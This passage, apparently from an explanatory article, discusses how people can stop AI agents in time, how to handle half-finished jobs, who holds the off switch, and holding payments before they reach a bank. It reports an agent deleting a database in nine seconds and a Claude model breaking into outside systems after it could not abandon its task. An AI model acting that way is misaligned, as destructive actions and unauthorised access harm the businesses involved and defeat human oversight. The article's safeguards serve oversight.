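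Both positions leave open how a person will know in time that a model needs stopping. OpenAI's halt system takes effect within 35 seconds of a decision, but PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds. A halt system is useful for a refund job that runs for eight hours, but it does little for a single command unless something delays that command first.

Stopping can also leave work half done. If someone halts the shop's migration between two batches, both price columns still work and the team can continue later. But if the halt comes while a refund is on its way to the payment company, the shop may not know whether the customer has received it. Developers should divide a job into small steps with a record after each, and let the current step finish unless finishing it would do harm. They should also let the agent stop itself. In the January incident, the Claude model broke into outside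 systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

It is also unclear who is authorised to stop the agent. The shop may own the agent, a laboratory the model and a hosting company the servers. Each could stop the agent in a different way, but a laboratory that shut down a faulty model would also cut off thousands of other businesses that use it. The shop should have its own off switch and a list of the tasks that will be left unfinished when anyone uses it.

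The shop has to hold the warehouse payment before the agent's request reaches the bank. A hold of one working day would give two people time to check the account and, if needed, cancel the transfer. The agent's credentials should not allow it to shorten the hold.
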